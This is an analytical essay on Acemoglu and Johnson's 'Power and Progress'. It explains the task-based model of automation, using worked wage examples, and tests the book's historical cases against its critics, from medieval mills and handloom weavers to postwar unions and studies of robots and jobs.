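# Power and Progress: Acemoglu and Johnson on technology, power and wages

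## The book's claim, and how wages can fall behind productivity

*Power and Progress* (2023), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is about who gains from new technology, from medieval farming to artificial intelligence (AI). Johnson is also a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. They argue that better technology makes general prosperity possible but does not guarantee it. Most people gain only if the technology makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that people choose whether these conditions are met, and that small elites have often made that choice.

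Acemoglu and Johnson won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson of the University of Chicago. The prize was for earlier work, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* as "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". Acemoglu connects this work to technology in the published version of his Nobel lecture, where he draws a parallel between the onset of European colonialism, the uneven spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and today's decisions about AI.

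### The productivity bandwagon

The authors' target is a belief that they call the productivity bandwagon. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, an article that restates the book's framework, describe it as the view that any increase in total productivity is ultimately good for workers, at least on average. (Usage varies. MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* applies the term to the happy outcome itself, in which workers do share the gains.)

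There is a good argument for the belief. Suppose a new machine lets each worker in a furniture factory make twice as many chairs. An extra worker now brings in more revenue than before, so the owner wants to hire. Rival firms with the same machine want to hire too, and because the number of workers is limited, the firms bid against each other and pay rises, even if no owner is generous. Employers in other trades must then match the better pay or lose their staff, so pay also rises for people whose own jobs have not changed. According to *Power and Progress*, a Markus' Academy summary of a lecture by Acemoglu, this bidding is why economists tend to think the bandwagon is guaranteed. Marcus Shera, who reviewed the book critically for the Independent Institute, agrees that many classic models of economic growth are built to produce this result.

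The reviewer in Open Letters Review's *Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu & Simon Johnson* doubts that anyone believes in the bandwagon in such a simple form, and finds the suggestion condescending. The complaint has some force, since the same review quotes chapter 1 of the book as granting that economists have long expected innovation to raise demand for some workers more than for others. But a person can believe in the bandwagon and still expect inequality and delay. In lecture slides, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) quote the technology investor Reid Hoffman: "Could we have a bad twenty years? Absolutely." Hoffman then says that people who work towards progress will have a better future than their present, which is the belief at issue.

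### Average and marginal productivity

The weak point in the furniture story is the claim that an extra worker brings in more revenue. The average productivity of labour is total output divided by the number of workers or hours. The marginal productivity of labour is the extra output from one more worker or hour. Employers consider marginal productivity when deciding whether to hire and how much to offer. If a machine makes chairs with hardly any human help, output per worker rises sharply, but an additional worker may add almost no output.

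In many textbook models, wages cannot fall behind productivity. Economists often describe an economy with a Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Here the marginal product of labour is (1−α) × Y/L, a constant fraction of output per worker, so anything that raises output per worker by 10 percent also raises the competitive wage by 10 percent.

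In other standard models, too, new technology almost never lowers wages. Economists used to represent a robot as better or cheaper capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, show that such improvements always raise wages if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Technology that multiplies workers' own output also raises wages, unless firms find it much harder to substitute capital for labour than the usual estimates suggest.

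Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, his frequent co-author, start instead from tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which requires design, component manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and many other tasks. The simplest version of the model ranks all the economy's tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Machines can do the tasks up to a point I, and people must do those beyond it. Automation is a rise in I, with machines taking over tasks that people did before. Firms use machines only where they are cheaper than labour.

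Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. Firms produce more because they have found a cheaper way to do some of the work, and this higher output pushes wages up by raising demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Meanwhile, the same number of workers share a narrower range of tasks, so each additional worker adds less to output. This displacement effect always lowers wages.

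### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the book. They use the simplest case of the Acemoglu-Restrepo model, with machines and workers equally good at every task and everyone in work. Let I be the share of tasks that machines do. Then

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1−I))^(1−I)

and the wage is (1−I) × Y/L. As long as I stays put, this is an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function and pay keeps step with output. Automation changes the exponents themselves, and that breaks the link. The table follows 100 workers as the machines' share of tasks rises from 0.4 to 0.5. "Machine rent" is the cost of using one unit of capital, which here does the same work as one worker.

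| Capital | Machines' share of tasks | Output per worker | Wage | Machine rent | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 4.92 | 2.95 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 50% |

In an economy with 100 units of capital, automation raises output per worker by 2 percent and cuts the wage by 15 percent. With 1,000 units, the same automation raises output per worker by 28 percent and the wage by 7 percent. In both economies, the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls from 60 to 50 percent.

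What separates the two cases is how much money the machines save. For a small rise in I, the proportional change in the wage is

d ln W / dI = ln(W/R) − 1/(1−I)

where W is the wage and R the machine rent. The first term is the productivity effect and the second the displacement effect. At I = 0.4 the wage rises only if labour costs more than about 5.3 times as much as the machine that replaces it. In the economy with little capital, labour costs 1.5 times as much, which is reason enough for a firm to buy the machine but far too little to make up for the displacement. In the economy with abundant capital the ratio is 15.

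Brilliant machines therefore threaten wages less than mediocre ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" automation, which is good enough for firms to adopt but raises productivity only a little. In slides for a talk on the book, Acemoglu and Johnson give the self-checkout kiosk as an example, saying that it shifts the cashier's work to the customer without improving productivity.

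Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a calculation in which machines and people are again equally productive in every task, but tasks are somewhat harder to substitute for one another. Displacement outweighs the other effects of automation, and wages fall, whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output. They put the American figure at about 3, which makes falling wages plausible in an economy like the American one. The calculation is still an example rather than an estimate, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that people and machines are equally productive.

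### When the capital stock can grow

The fall in the first pair of rows also depends on the capital stock staying at 100. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people have a reason to build more. If they build enough to bring the rent back down to 0.78, capital grows to about 163. Output per worker is then 2.55, 30 percent above where it started, and the wage is 1.28, about 8 percent above where it started.

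Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Tasks at work*. If capital is available in any quantity at a constant price, all markets are competitive and production has constant returns to scale, automation must raise the average wage. Automation lowers costs, but the owners of capital get no more per machine than before and competition leaves firms with no extra profit, so the saving must go to workers. The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on how fast investment responds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical study of wages on the way to artificial general intelligence, gives a formula for the share of output that a society must invest to cancel automation's effect on wages. Faster automation requires a larger share.

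Some workers' wages can fall even when the average wage rises. In the 2025 model, workers belong to groups with different skills, and in its simplest form no group can move into another's tasks. If output grows by 2 percent while machines take over 10 percent of one group's tasks, that group's wage falls by about 8 percent, assuming tasks substitute for one another as they do in the table. Everyone else's wage rises by 2 percent.

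In the theory, automation always reduces the labour share. It can also depress pay while investment catches up, and it can leave particular groups worse off even when average pay rises. But the theory does not show that automation makes workers in general poorer.

### What can rescue wages

Large productivity gains are one way wages can still rise, as the economy with abundant capital shows. These gains can come without further automation. If engineers improve the machines used for tasks that are already automated, nobody loses work and wages rise.

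Automation can also lead to hiring elsewhere. If an automating industry cuts its prices, it may sell so much more that it needs extra people for its remaining manual tasks, depending on how strongly customers respond. Its suppliers and customers may expand too, as handloom weaving did for a time after machines made yarn cheap. And people whose incomes have risen spend the money on other things, which creates work for those who make them. Acemoglu and Johnson accept all these channels, but argue that none is certain to be large enough, and that capital tends to gain more than labour even when they work.

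Acemoglu and Johnson put most weight on new tasks, kinds of work that a technology creates and that people do better than machines. Radiology, for example, could not exist before the equipment it uses. Ride-hailing and delivery jobs that depend on smartphones and satellite positioning are another example. New tasks widen the range of work in which employers need people, which reverses the crowding that automation causes. In the framework of *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share.

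Acemoglu and colleagues warn against confusing new tasks with better tools. A better drill makes a worker more productive at drilling. But if builders want only slightly more holes, they need fewer hours of drilling, and the wages of people who drill can fall. A technology that "augments" workers therefore does not necessarily raise their pay.

### Bargaining power

Up to here employers have paid workers exactly what the last hire adds, because competition forced them to. Many real wages come out of bargaining instead, open or tacit. A standard way to write this down is

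wage = outside option + worker's share × (output − outside option)

where output is what the worker produces in the job and the outside option is what the worker could get by leaving. The worker's share stands for bargaining power. Take an outside option of 4, output of 10 and a share of 0.5: the wage is 7. Now let a new technology raise output to 14 while the worker's share drops to 0.25. The wage falls to 6.5, although the worker has become 40 percent more productive. Had the share stayed at 0.5, the wage would have risen to 9. (These numbers too are an illustration.)

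A technology can itself lower the worker's share. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of monitoring equipment, since an employer who can watch people closely has less need to pay them well to keep up their effort. Coercion is the extreme case, because a serf or slave cannot leave and so has almost no outside option. In models of coerced labour, higher productivity can go together with lower pay.

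### Two conditions for shared prosperity

Together, these mechanisms give the book's two requirements for the bandwagon, which Shera quotes as "improvements in worker marginal productivity and sufficient bargaining power for labor".

The second half of that phrase addresses an objection from Sarewitz (2024), a critical reviewer, that the argument depends on replacing productivity with marginal productivity. This is a fair description of the task model, but it leaves out bargaining, where a worker's pay can fall even when their own productivity has risen.

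Plenty of one condition also cannot make up for a lack of the other. In *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, Acemoglu (2023) considers what would have happened after the Second World War if automation had advanced quickly and no new tasks had appeared. He argues that minimum wages and collective bargaining would not have created good jobs, and would have given firms another reason to automate by making labour more expensive. With new tasks available, the same rules prevented firms from relying on low wages and pushed them to invest in well-paid work. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it makes the book's advice harder to put into practice, because a government that strengthens unions without changing what engineers build could speed up the displacement it wants to prevent.

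Acemoglu and Johnson accept that technology has made people richer. They write that wages, consumption and living standards have "certainly improved" since the Industrial Revolution, and the prologue, as summarized by the consultancy Principus in *Power and Progress*, counts people today among the beneficiaries of progress. But they dispute that this improvement was inevitable, and that it came soon enough for the people who lived through the change. Asked about the bandwagon in an interview with Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson described it as the notion that everybody gains eventually, and said the problem was the "eventually".

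## Gains that did not reach workers: medieval farming and the early Industrial Revolution

*Power and Progress* describes two long periods in which technology improved but most workers saw little of the benefit: the Middle Ages (chapter 4) and the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution (chapters 5 and 6).

### Medieval farming

Medieval farmers found several ways to get more from the land. Heavy ploughs turned clay soils that older ploughs could only scratch. Under a three-field rotation, a village left a third of its land fallow each year instead of half, so the sown area grew by a third. Horses worked faster than oxen. Water mills, and from the twelfth century windmills, replaced the slow daily work of grinding grain by hand.

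Peasants made up nearly 90 percent of the population, and according to the book they gained almost nothing. An MIT News article on the book (2023) reports that British peasants had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300, that life expectancy was about 25 years and that chronic malnutrition was widespread. Johnson calls every European cathedral "a symbol of despair and expropriation".

Lords had several ways of taking the surplus. Unfree peasants owed them days of unpaid work on the lord's fields, where any extra output belonged to the lord. These peasants could not lawfully leave to look for better terms. On many manors, tenants also had to use the lord's mill and pay with part of their grain, so the lord earned income from the labour the mill saved them. The Church collected a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, and spent heavily on building.

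Jocelin of Brakelond, a monk at Bury St Edmunds in the late twelfth century, described in his chronicle what happened to a competitor (an English translation is available online from Fordham University). A dean named Herbert put up a windmill, and Abbot Samson ordered his men to pull it down. Herbert protested that nobody should be denied the use of the wind and that he meant to grind only his own corn. Samson answered that he was as grateful as if Herbert had cut off both the abbot's feet, and swore to eat no bread until the mill was gone. Herbert consulted his son and had the mill destroyed before the abbot's men arrived.

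Samson said that the townspeople were free, so he had no lawful way to stop them from taking their corn to Herbert. Instead, he controlled who could build a mill. He added that he would not have tolerated even the new mill of the cellarer, the monk in charge of the abbey's provisions, if it had not been there before he became abbot. A second miller would have given the townspeople somewhere else to grind their corn, and the abbot had the legal power to remove that choice. Unfree peasants had even less choice, because a lord could order them to use his mill.

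### The Black Death objection

In a review for the TLS (2023), Paul Seabright, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, says that the book's account of medieval peasants "is not true". Real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death plague of the late 1340s, which he argues shows that elites could not hold peasants at the breadline. Wages began to fall again more than a century later. Seabright attributes this to population growth, since nobody had restored feudalism.

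This objection does not refute the book's claim of no gain, which concerns the years from 1100 to 1300, before the plague. It is more damaging to the book's account of causes. England's population more than doubled in the two centuries or so before 1300. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest. Better ploughs and mills could therefore have fed more peasants without making any of them richer, even under lenient lords.

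But population growth does not explain why a share of the harvest went to the Church, or why Samson could forbid a mill. The plague also did not free peasants everywhere. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that serfdom withered in western Europe after the Black Death, while landlords in the east later tightened it. Power is a good explanation of who received the surplus in medieval England, but a weaker one of why the ordinary peasant stayed poor for two hundred years.

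### Spinning and the power loom

The British cotton industry is a better test because wage records survive and machines had opposite effects on its two main steps, spinning cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth.

Spinning changed first. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collect in their 2024 article. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Many people who had spun at home lost that work. But all the cheap yarn needed weavers, and weaving was still a hand trade that a family could learn easily and practise at home with little capital. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many of the recruits were former spinners. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800,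 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. (The raw cotton came increasingly from enslaved people in the American South, another of the book's cases of progress that brought misery to those who did the work.)

The power loom created no such boom in a related trade. It mechanised weaving, the trade that had taken in the spinners, and spinning was already done by machine. Cheaper cloth did little for other industries either, because clothing was a small part of what people bought. The first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, but by the mid-1820s a boy tending two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

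| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay (pence) | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay (pence) | 121 | 124 |
| Average pay, both groups (pence) | 200 | 108 |

Handloom weavers' real pay fell by more than half in these fourteen years. According to a parliamentary committee of 1835, a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline as the weavers, who were petitioning for help and had a motive to exaggerate. The weekly figures may understate the loss, since weavers were paid by the piece and seem to have worked longer hours as rates fell.

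The power loom can hardly have caused most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton had been falling since 1800, when practically all weaving was still done by hand, and in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 11,000 factory weavers, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. A likelier cause is how easy weaving was to take up, since the number of weavers grew by 30 percent while their pay collapsed. Mechanised spinning may have contributed by removing one of the other kinds of work open to these families. The power loom better explains the decline after 1820. Handloom pay dropped to 75 pence by 1830, Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to about 40,000 in 1850.

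### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 a factory worker earned about 25 percent more than a handloom weaver, yet few weavers moved. The historian David Landes attributed this to their obstinate refusal to give up independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that this was part of the reason, but stress that the weavers had few alternatives. Cotton factories did not expand fast enough before the 1820s to employ many of them, and factory owners favoured women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Coal miners in Northumberland earned no more per day in 1822 than in 1800, and the enclosure of common land had probably made it harder to return to farming.

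Those who did go into the factories gave up a good deal. The historian E.P. Thompson, who published *The Making of the English Working Class* in the 1960s, described households where children wound bobbins, the wife took turns at the loom, the family ate when it chose, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing". Factory hands worked long, fixed hours under supervision. Thompson thought that a man who entered the mill lost standing as well as freedom, however poor he had been before.

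He also lost bargaining power. Weavers had sold cloth rather than labour, and even those who worked for a large merchant had alternatives. Factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had quit another employer in the area. The law forbade workers to make similar agreements, and the government never enforced it against employers. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in an event known as the Peterloo Massacre.

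Votes and unions would probably not have saved handloom weaving, because nobody could have kept the price of handwoven cloth up for long once a much more productive machine was competing with it. They might have won the weavers time or compensation. The argument that power determines who gains from technology fits the factory workers better. Their real pay hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, while successful mill owners made fortunes.

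### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first believed in the productivity bandwagon. When the writer John Barton told him in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce it. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* and wrote that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

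The chapter's central example is an employer who has half his workers build a machine. While they build it, they produce no food or other necessities, so the employer has less to hire people with the following year. In Ricardo's figures, the fund for wages falls from £13,000 to £5,500 while profits stay the same, so the owner has no reason to avoid the change.

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, sat on the committee that dealt with poor relief, and said in his first speech that wages were too low to support the labouring classes. The suggestion is plausible but circumstantial. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that no one has identified when he changed his mind, and Ricardo's example involves an imaginary farmer and manufacturer, not power looms. Ricardo's meaning is also open to dispute. The economic historian Joel Mokyr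 and two colleagues read him as saying that higher productivity would, in the long run, increase saving and therefore demand for labour.

### Wages in the whole economy

No one disputes that the weavers were ruined, but the book's claim is about most working people, and cotton made up only 7 to 8 percent of the British economy in 1811–1813. Economic historians have argued for decades about what everyone else earned and what prices they paid.

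Between 1770 and 1833, real wages rose 21 percent by Charles Feinstein's estimates and 40 percent by Gregory Clark's. Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, who use farm wages and adjust for population movement between counties, get 8 percent with Robert Allen's price index and 13 percent with Clark's. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices. They stress that in each series real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s (Clark) or the mid to late 1820s (Feinstein and Allen).

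Slow wage growth can be blamed on how gains were shared only if there were gains to share. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) compared Allen's rather pessimistic wage series with newer estimates of output.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% |
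| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 65.3% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2% |

In the fifty years to 1820, earnings rose by about 12 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent. If earnings had kept pace with output per worker, workers would scarcely have noticed the difference. The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of workers, and steam power added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830.

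Population was also growing fast, at 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, up from 0.36 percent earlier in the century. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He repeats in a later survey, Crafts (2021), that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome in the circumstances. Seabright's point about the Middle Ages therefore also applies to the early Industrial Revolution, where better figures support it.

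The labour share column matters most for the book's theory, in which automation always lowers that share. Allen had earlier found that it fell from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 44.4 percent in 1860. He had only a cost-of-living index, which tracks the prices of what workers buy. Labour's share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the economy produces, and the two sets of prices diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper. Using an index of output prices, Crafts finds no fall after 1800. Profits did take a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts also sees new kinds of work appearing before 1850, earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson think they became widespread. Lower-middle-class occupations supported 8.6 percent of families in 1798 and 15.4 percent in 1846.

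The lag was still real. Between 1820 and 1840, as the power loom spread, output per worker rose by 24 percent and real earnings by 14 percent. Wage series also leave out much of the harm of living in industrial towns. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 residents, and cholera and typhus were recurrent. A worker whose real wage held steady between 1800 and 1830, but who moved from a village to such a town, was very likely worse off.

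### What started the upturn

In a summary of the book, Acemoglu and Johnson write that the first hundred years of English industrialization brought working people "stagnant incomes", and in the book itself they describe almost a hundred years without gains. They are more careful in their 2024 article, where they date the upturn in economy-wide real wages to some time in the 1830s, about sixty years after the first spinning factories. The hundred-year figure fits cotton factory workers best, but even in cotton it ignores the years when handloom weavers did well.

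The earlier date for wage growth is a problem for the argument that wages rose because workers gained power. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, restricted them the next year and gave them secure legal standing only in 1871. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most urban working men had to wait until 1867. Yet real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. Very few workers could vote in the 1840s, when real wages rose by 17 percent on Crafts's figures, more than twice as fast as output per worker.

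Rising demand for labour is a more likely cause. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that new tasks first became important in the railway age. Votes and unions are a more convincing explanation for the changes after 1850, when factory hours and conditions improved, child labour declined and wages kept rising along with profits. But technology was also creating more work for people then, and one country's history is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

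### Similar machines in Asia

In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks why textile machinery would have held down wages in Britain when it did not do so elsewhere. Clothing was China's largest export category in 1995, and Chinese garment workers' wages soared as the country came to make most of the world's clothes. Bangladesh has also specialized in clothing, and incomes there have tripled since 1990. Smith suspects that British wages stagnated because productivity stagnated, and cites Crafts in support.

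Clothing exporters such as China and Bangladesh are only loosely comparable to early industrial Britain. Their factories mostly cut and sew, and sewing still needs a person at almost every machine, whereas the power loom was designed to use as few workers as possible. Both countries also adopted mature technology all at once and sold to a world market, so their factories could draw millions of people out of poor farming without first ruining as many weavers at home. Acemoglu and Johnson would expect wages to rise under those conditions.

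China is harder to reconcile with the book's other requirement, that workers have power. Its government allows neither independent unions nor competitive national elections, yet wages soared because employers needed more and more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that workers have a kind of bargaining power when employers compete to hire them. That is true, but it would make power a result of strong demand for labour, whereas the book treats it as a separate condition.

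## Shared prosperity in the twentieth century and its end after 1980

In the three decades after the Second World War, income per person grew by about 2 percent or more a year in over a dozen industrial countries, and inequality fell in most of them. In an interview with Zickuhr, *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu calls these decades unparalleled in human history. Chapter 7 of *Power and Progress* argues that both of the book's conditions for shared prosperity held in these years, and chapter 8 argues that both failed after about 1980.

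### Electricity and mass production

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Electric motors let engineers power each machine separately and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Factories produced far more, and they needed machine operators, maintenance staff, engineers to plan production, and clerks to track parts and orders.

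Comparing farming with industry shows why such jobs mattered. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that labour's share of income in American agriculture fell from 33 percent in about 1850 to 17 percent in about 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced hand work. In industry, labour's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. They attribute this rise to new factory jobs, which were followed by clerical jobs.

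Chapter 7 describes interchangeable parts, the basis of mass production, as a way for workers without craft skills to make good products. Smith asks how this differs from the British textile machines that Acemoglu and Johnson blame for low wages. One possible answer comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who suggest that America grew rapidly in the nineteenth century because labour there was scarce and expensive, so machines saved more money and did more for wages. But this explanation attributes the difference to the labour market, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson stress the kind of technology.

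The book also calls Henry Ford a pioneer of "a more cooperative relationship" with workers. After Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, so many men quit that in 1914 he roughly doubled basic pay, to five dollars a day, even though they had no union. Smith objects that Ford hired thugs to gun down union organisers. Ford's company did use violence against organisers in the 1930s, and it recognised a union only in 1941. Ford paid well to keep his workers and fought their attempts to bargain, which makes him a poor example of cooperation.

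### Unions and training

American workers gained a firm legal right to bargain collectively in 1935. Public pensions and unemployment insurance also made losing a job less costly, which strengthened workers' position even where they had no union.

Automation continued throughout the decades of shared prosperity. Numerically controlled machine tools, for example, follow coded instructions instead of a machinist's hand. According to chapter 7, training was the central issue for unions in the 1960s, and they insisted on provisions that would give workers the skills to run the new machinery.

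Acemoglu gave Zickuhr two American examples of unions negotiating over new technology. The United Auto Workers sometimes bargained with General Motors so that automation came with training, new job titles and machinery that helped workers. On the West Coast, the longshoremen's union accepted shipping containers and won a reorganisation of dock work. Acemoglu says this led to more employment and higher wages, though he gives no figures. Some members of both unions opposed the policy, and later leaders did not always repeat it.

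He finds better examples in the Nordic countries, where unions bargain for a whole industry, and in Germany, where works councils discuss new technology with management. American unions usually bargain with a single workplace, so an employer that gets rid of its union gains a cost advantage over competitors. This gives managers a strong reason to fight unions and makes cooperation over technology harder.

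### What changed after 1980

In the book's account, companies used computers mainly to automate office and factory work, and created few new tasks for people without degrees. Unions lost strength. Managers also adopted a doctrine, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that a company's responsibility is to make profits for its shareholders, and came to see labour as a cost to cut. As an example of how norms changed, Acemoglu says few Americans today object when a chief executive takes a $10 million bonus while laying off workers, which would have been unacceptable in 1950.

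*Power and Progress* reports that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were long-term unemployed or out of the labour force rose from about 6 percent in the 1960s to about 12 percent now.

Critics dispute how badly workers have done. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists stagnant wages among the "standard bromides" about technology. Smith points out that real hourly pay including benefits has risen slowly since 1973, and says it has largely kept pace with productivity. But *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) reports that since the late 1970s only the top tenth of earners have had wage growth close to productivity growth. These claims are compatible because high earners pull up the average. Average pay has risen, but most workers have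 received less than a proportional share of the gains.

Wages also don't measure what people gain as consumers. Reason's reviewer mentions writing *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* (2023) without a secretary or typist, and Seabright complains in the TLS that the book ignores the vast library the internet has opened to everyone. These benefits are large, but they do not replace a typist's lost income.

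### Measuring automation and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure the change. They began with the total pay of American private-sector workers per head of population. Its growth depends on growth in output per person, on whether the economy shifts towards industries that spend more on labour, and on how firms respond when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital. After allowing for these, they treated any remaining fall in an industry's labour share as displacement by automation, and any remaining rise as the effect of new tasks.

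| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Contribution of productivity | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Contribution of displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Contribution of new tasks | 0.47 | 0.35 |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly made up for the work lost to automation. In the second, automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, and the gap reduced demand for labour by a cumulative 10 percent. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year.

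The same figures support one of Smith's main objections, that pay grew slowly because productivity did. Growth in total pay fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods, and slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points, nearly three-quarters of the fall. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that automation is partly to blame for weak productivity growth, because so much automation is "so-so" and raises productivity only a little.

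A more serious difficulty is that Acemoglu and Restrepo infer tasks from labour shares, assuming that markets are competitive, instead of observing tasks directly. If an industry's labour share falls because employers have broken a union, their method counts the fall as automation. They found that their estimates fit separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, which makes the technological explanation more credible but does not rule out a role for power.

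Smith suspects circular reasoning here. He notes that electricity replaced candle-making as well as creating new industries, and that information technology has created work for web designers and app developers, and he asks how anyone knows which effect was larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo do credit computers with many new tasks. They cite an estimate that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. They claim that new tasks no longer kept up with automation, a claim that depends on the labour-share calculation.

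### Robots in firms and in local labour markets

Industrial robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can count them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its existing mix of industries and the spread of robots in those industries. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population employed by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The zones most exposed after 1990 had followed similar trends to other zones before then, so the robots had probably not just gone to places already in decline.

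MIT Sloan puts the number of US jobs lost to robots at about 400,000. That is a small share of the roughly 150 million jobs in the economy, so robots alone cannot explain what happened to American workers.

Smith lists later studies that associate robots with higher employment, including studies of Canadian companies, Spanish manufacturers and Japanese nursing homes. The American study compares places, but he describes it as finding that companies with more robots employ fewer people. The two can differ, because a company can add workers while employment in the surrounding area falls.

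Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 100 chairs a day. One buys robots, needs only 0.6 workers per chair and cuts its price. Its sales rise to 180 chairs, while its rival's fall to 40. The firm with robots now employs 108 people and the rival 40. A study of companies would find that the adopter hired, although the two firms together have cut 52 jobs out of 200. (The numbers are an illustration.)

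Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in French manufacturing in *Competing with Robots* (2020). At firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, hours worked rose by 10.9 percent and wages rose modestly, MIT News reports. But a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use reduced employment across the industry by 3.2 percent, because adopters took business from their competitors.

Competition between firms cannot explain everything on Smith's list. One study on it, Mann and Püttmann (2018), tracked automation through patents and found that it raised employment in local labour markets, though not in all of them. Conditions in each country may matter too. Acemoglu and Restrepo observe that automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing and firms automate because they are short of workers. The American result is credible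 for American robots but weak evidence about automation elsewhere.

The robot estimate is also weak evidence about computers. In Chapter 8, Acemoglu and Johnson call digital technologies "the graveyard of shared prosperity". Yet according to Smith, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to information technology as a whole had either no effect or a positive effect on employment and wages. That category includes both software that replaces clerks and software that helps engineers, so the average could hide harm to some workers. In the 2017 version of the robot study, Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that the effect of robots is distinct from that of other information technology. This makes the robot estimate more reliable, but it also means that the estimate cannot support the claim that digital technology in general harms workers.

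### Automation and wage inequality

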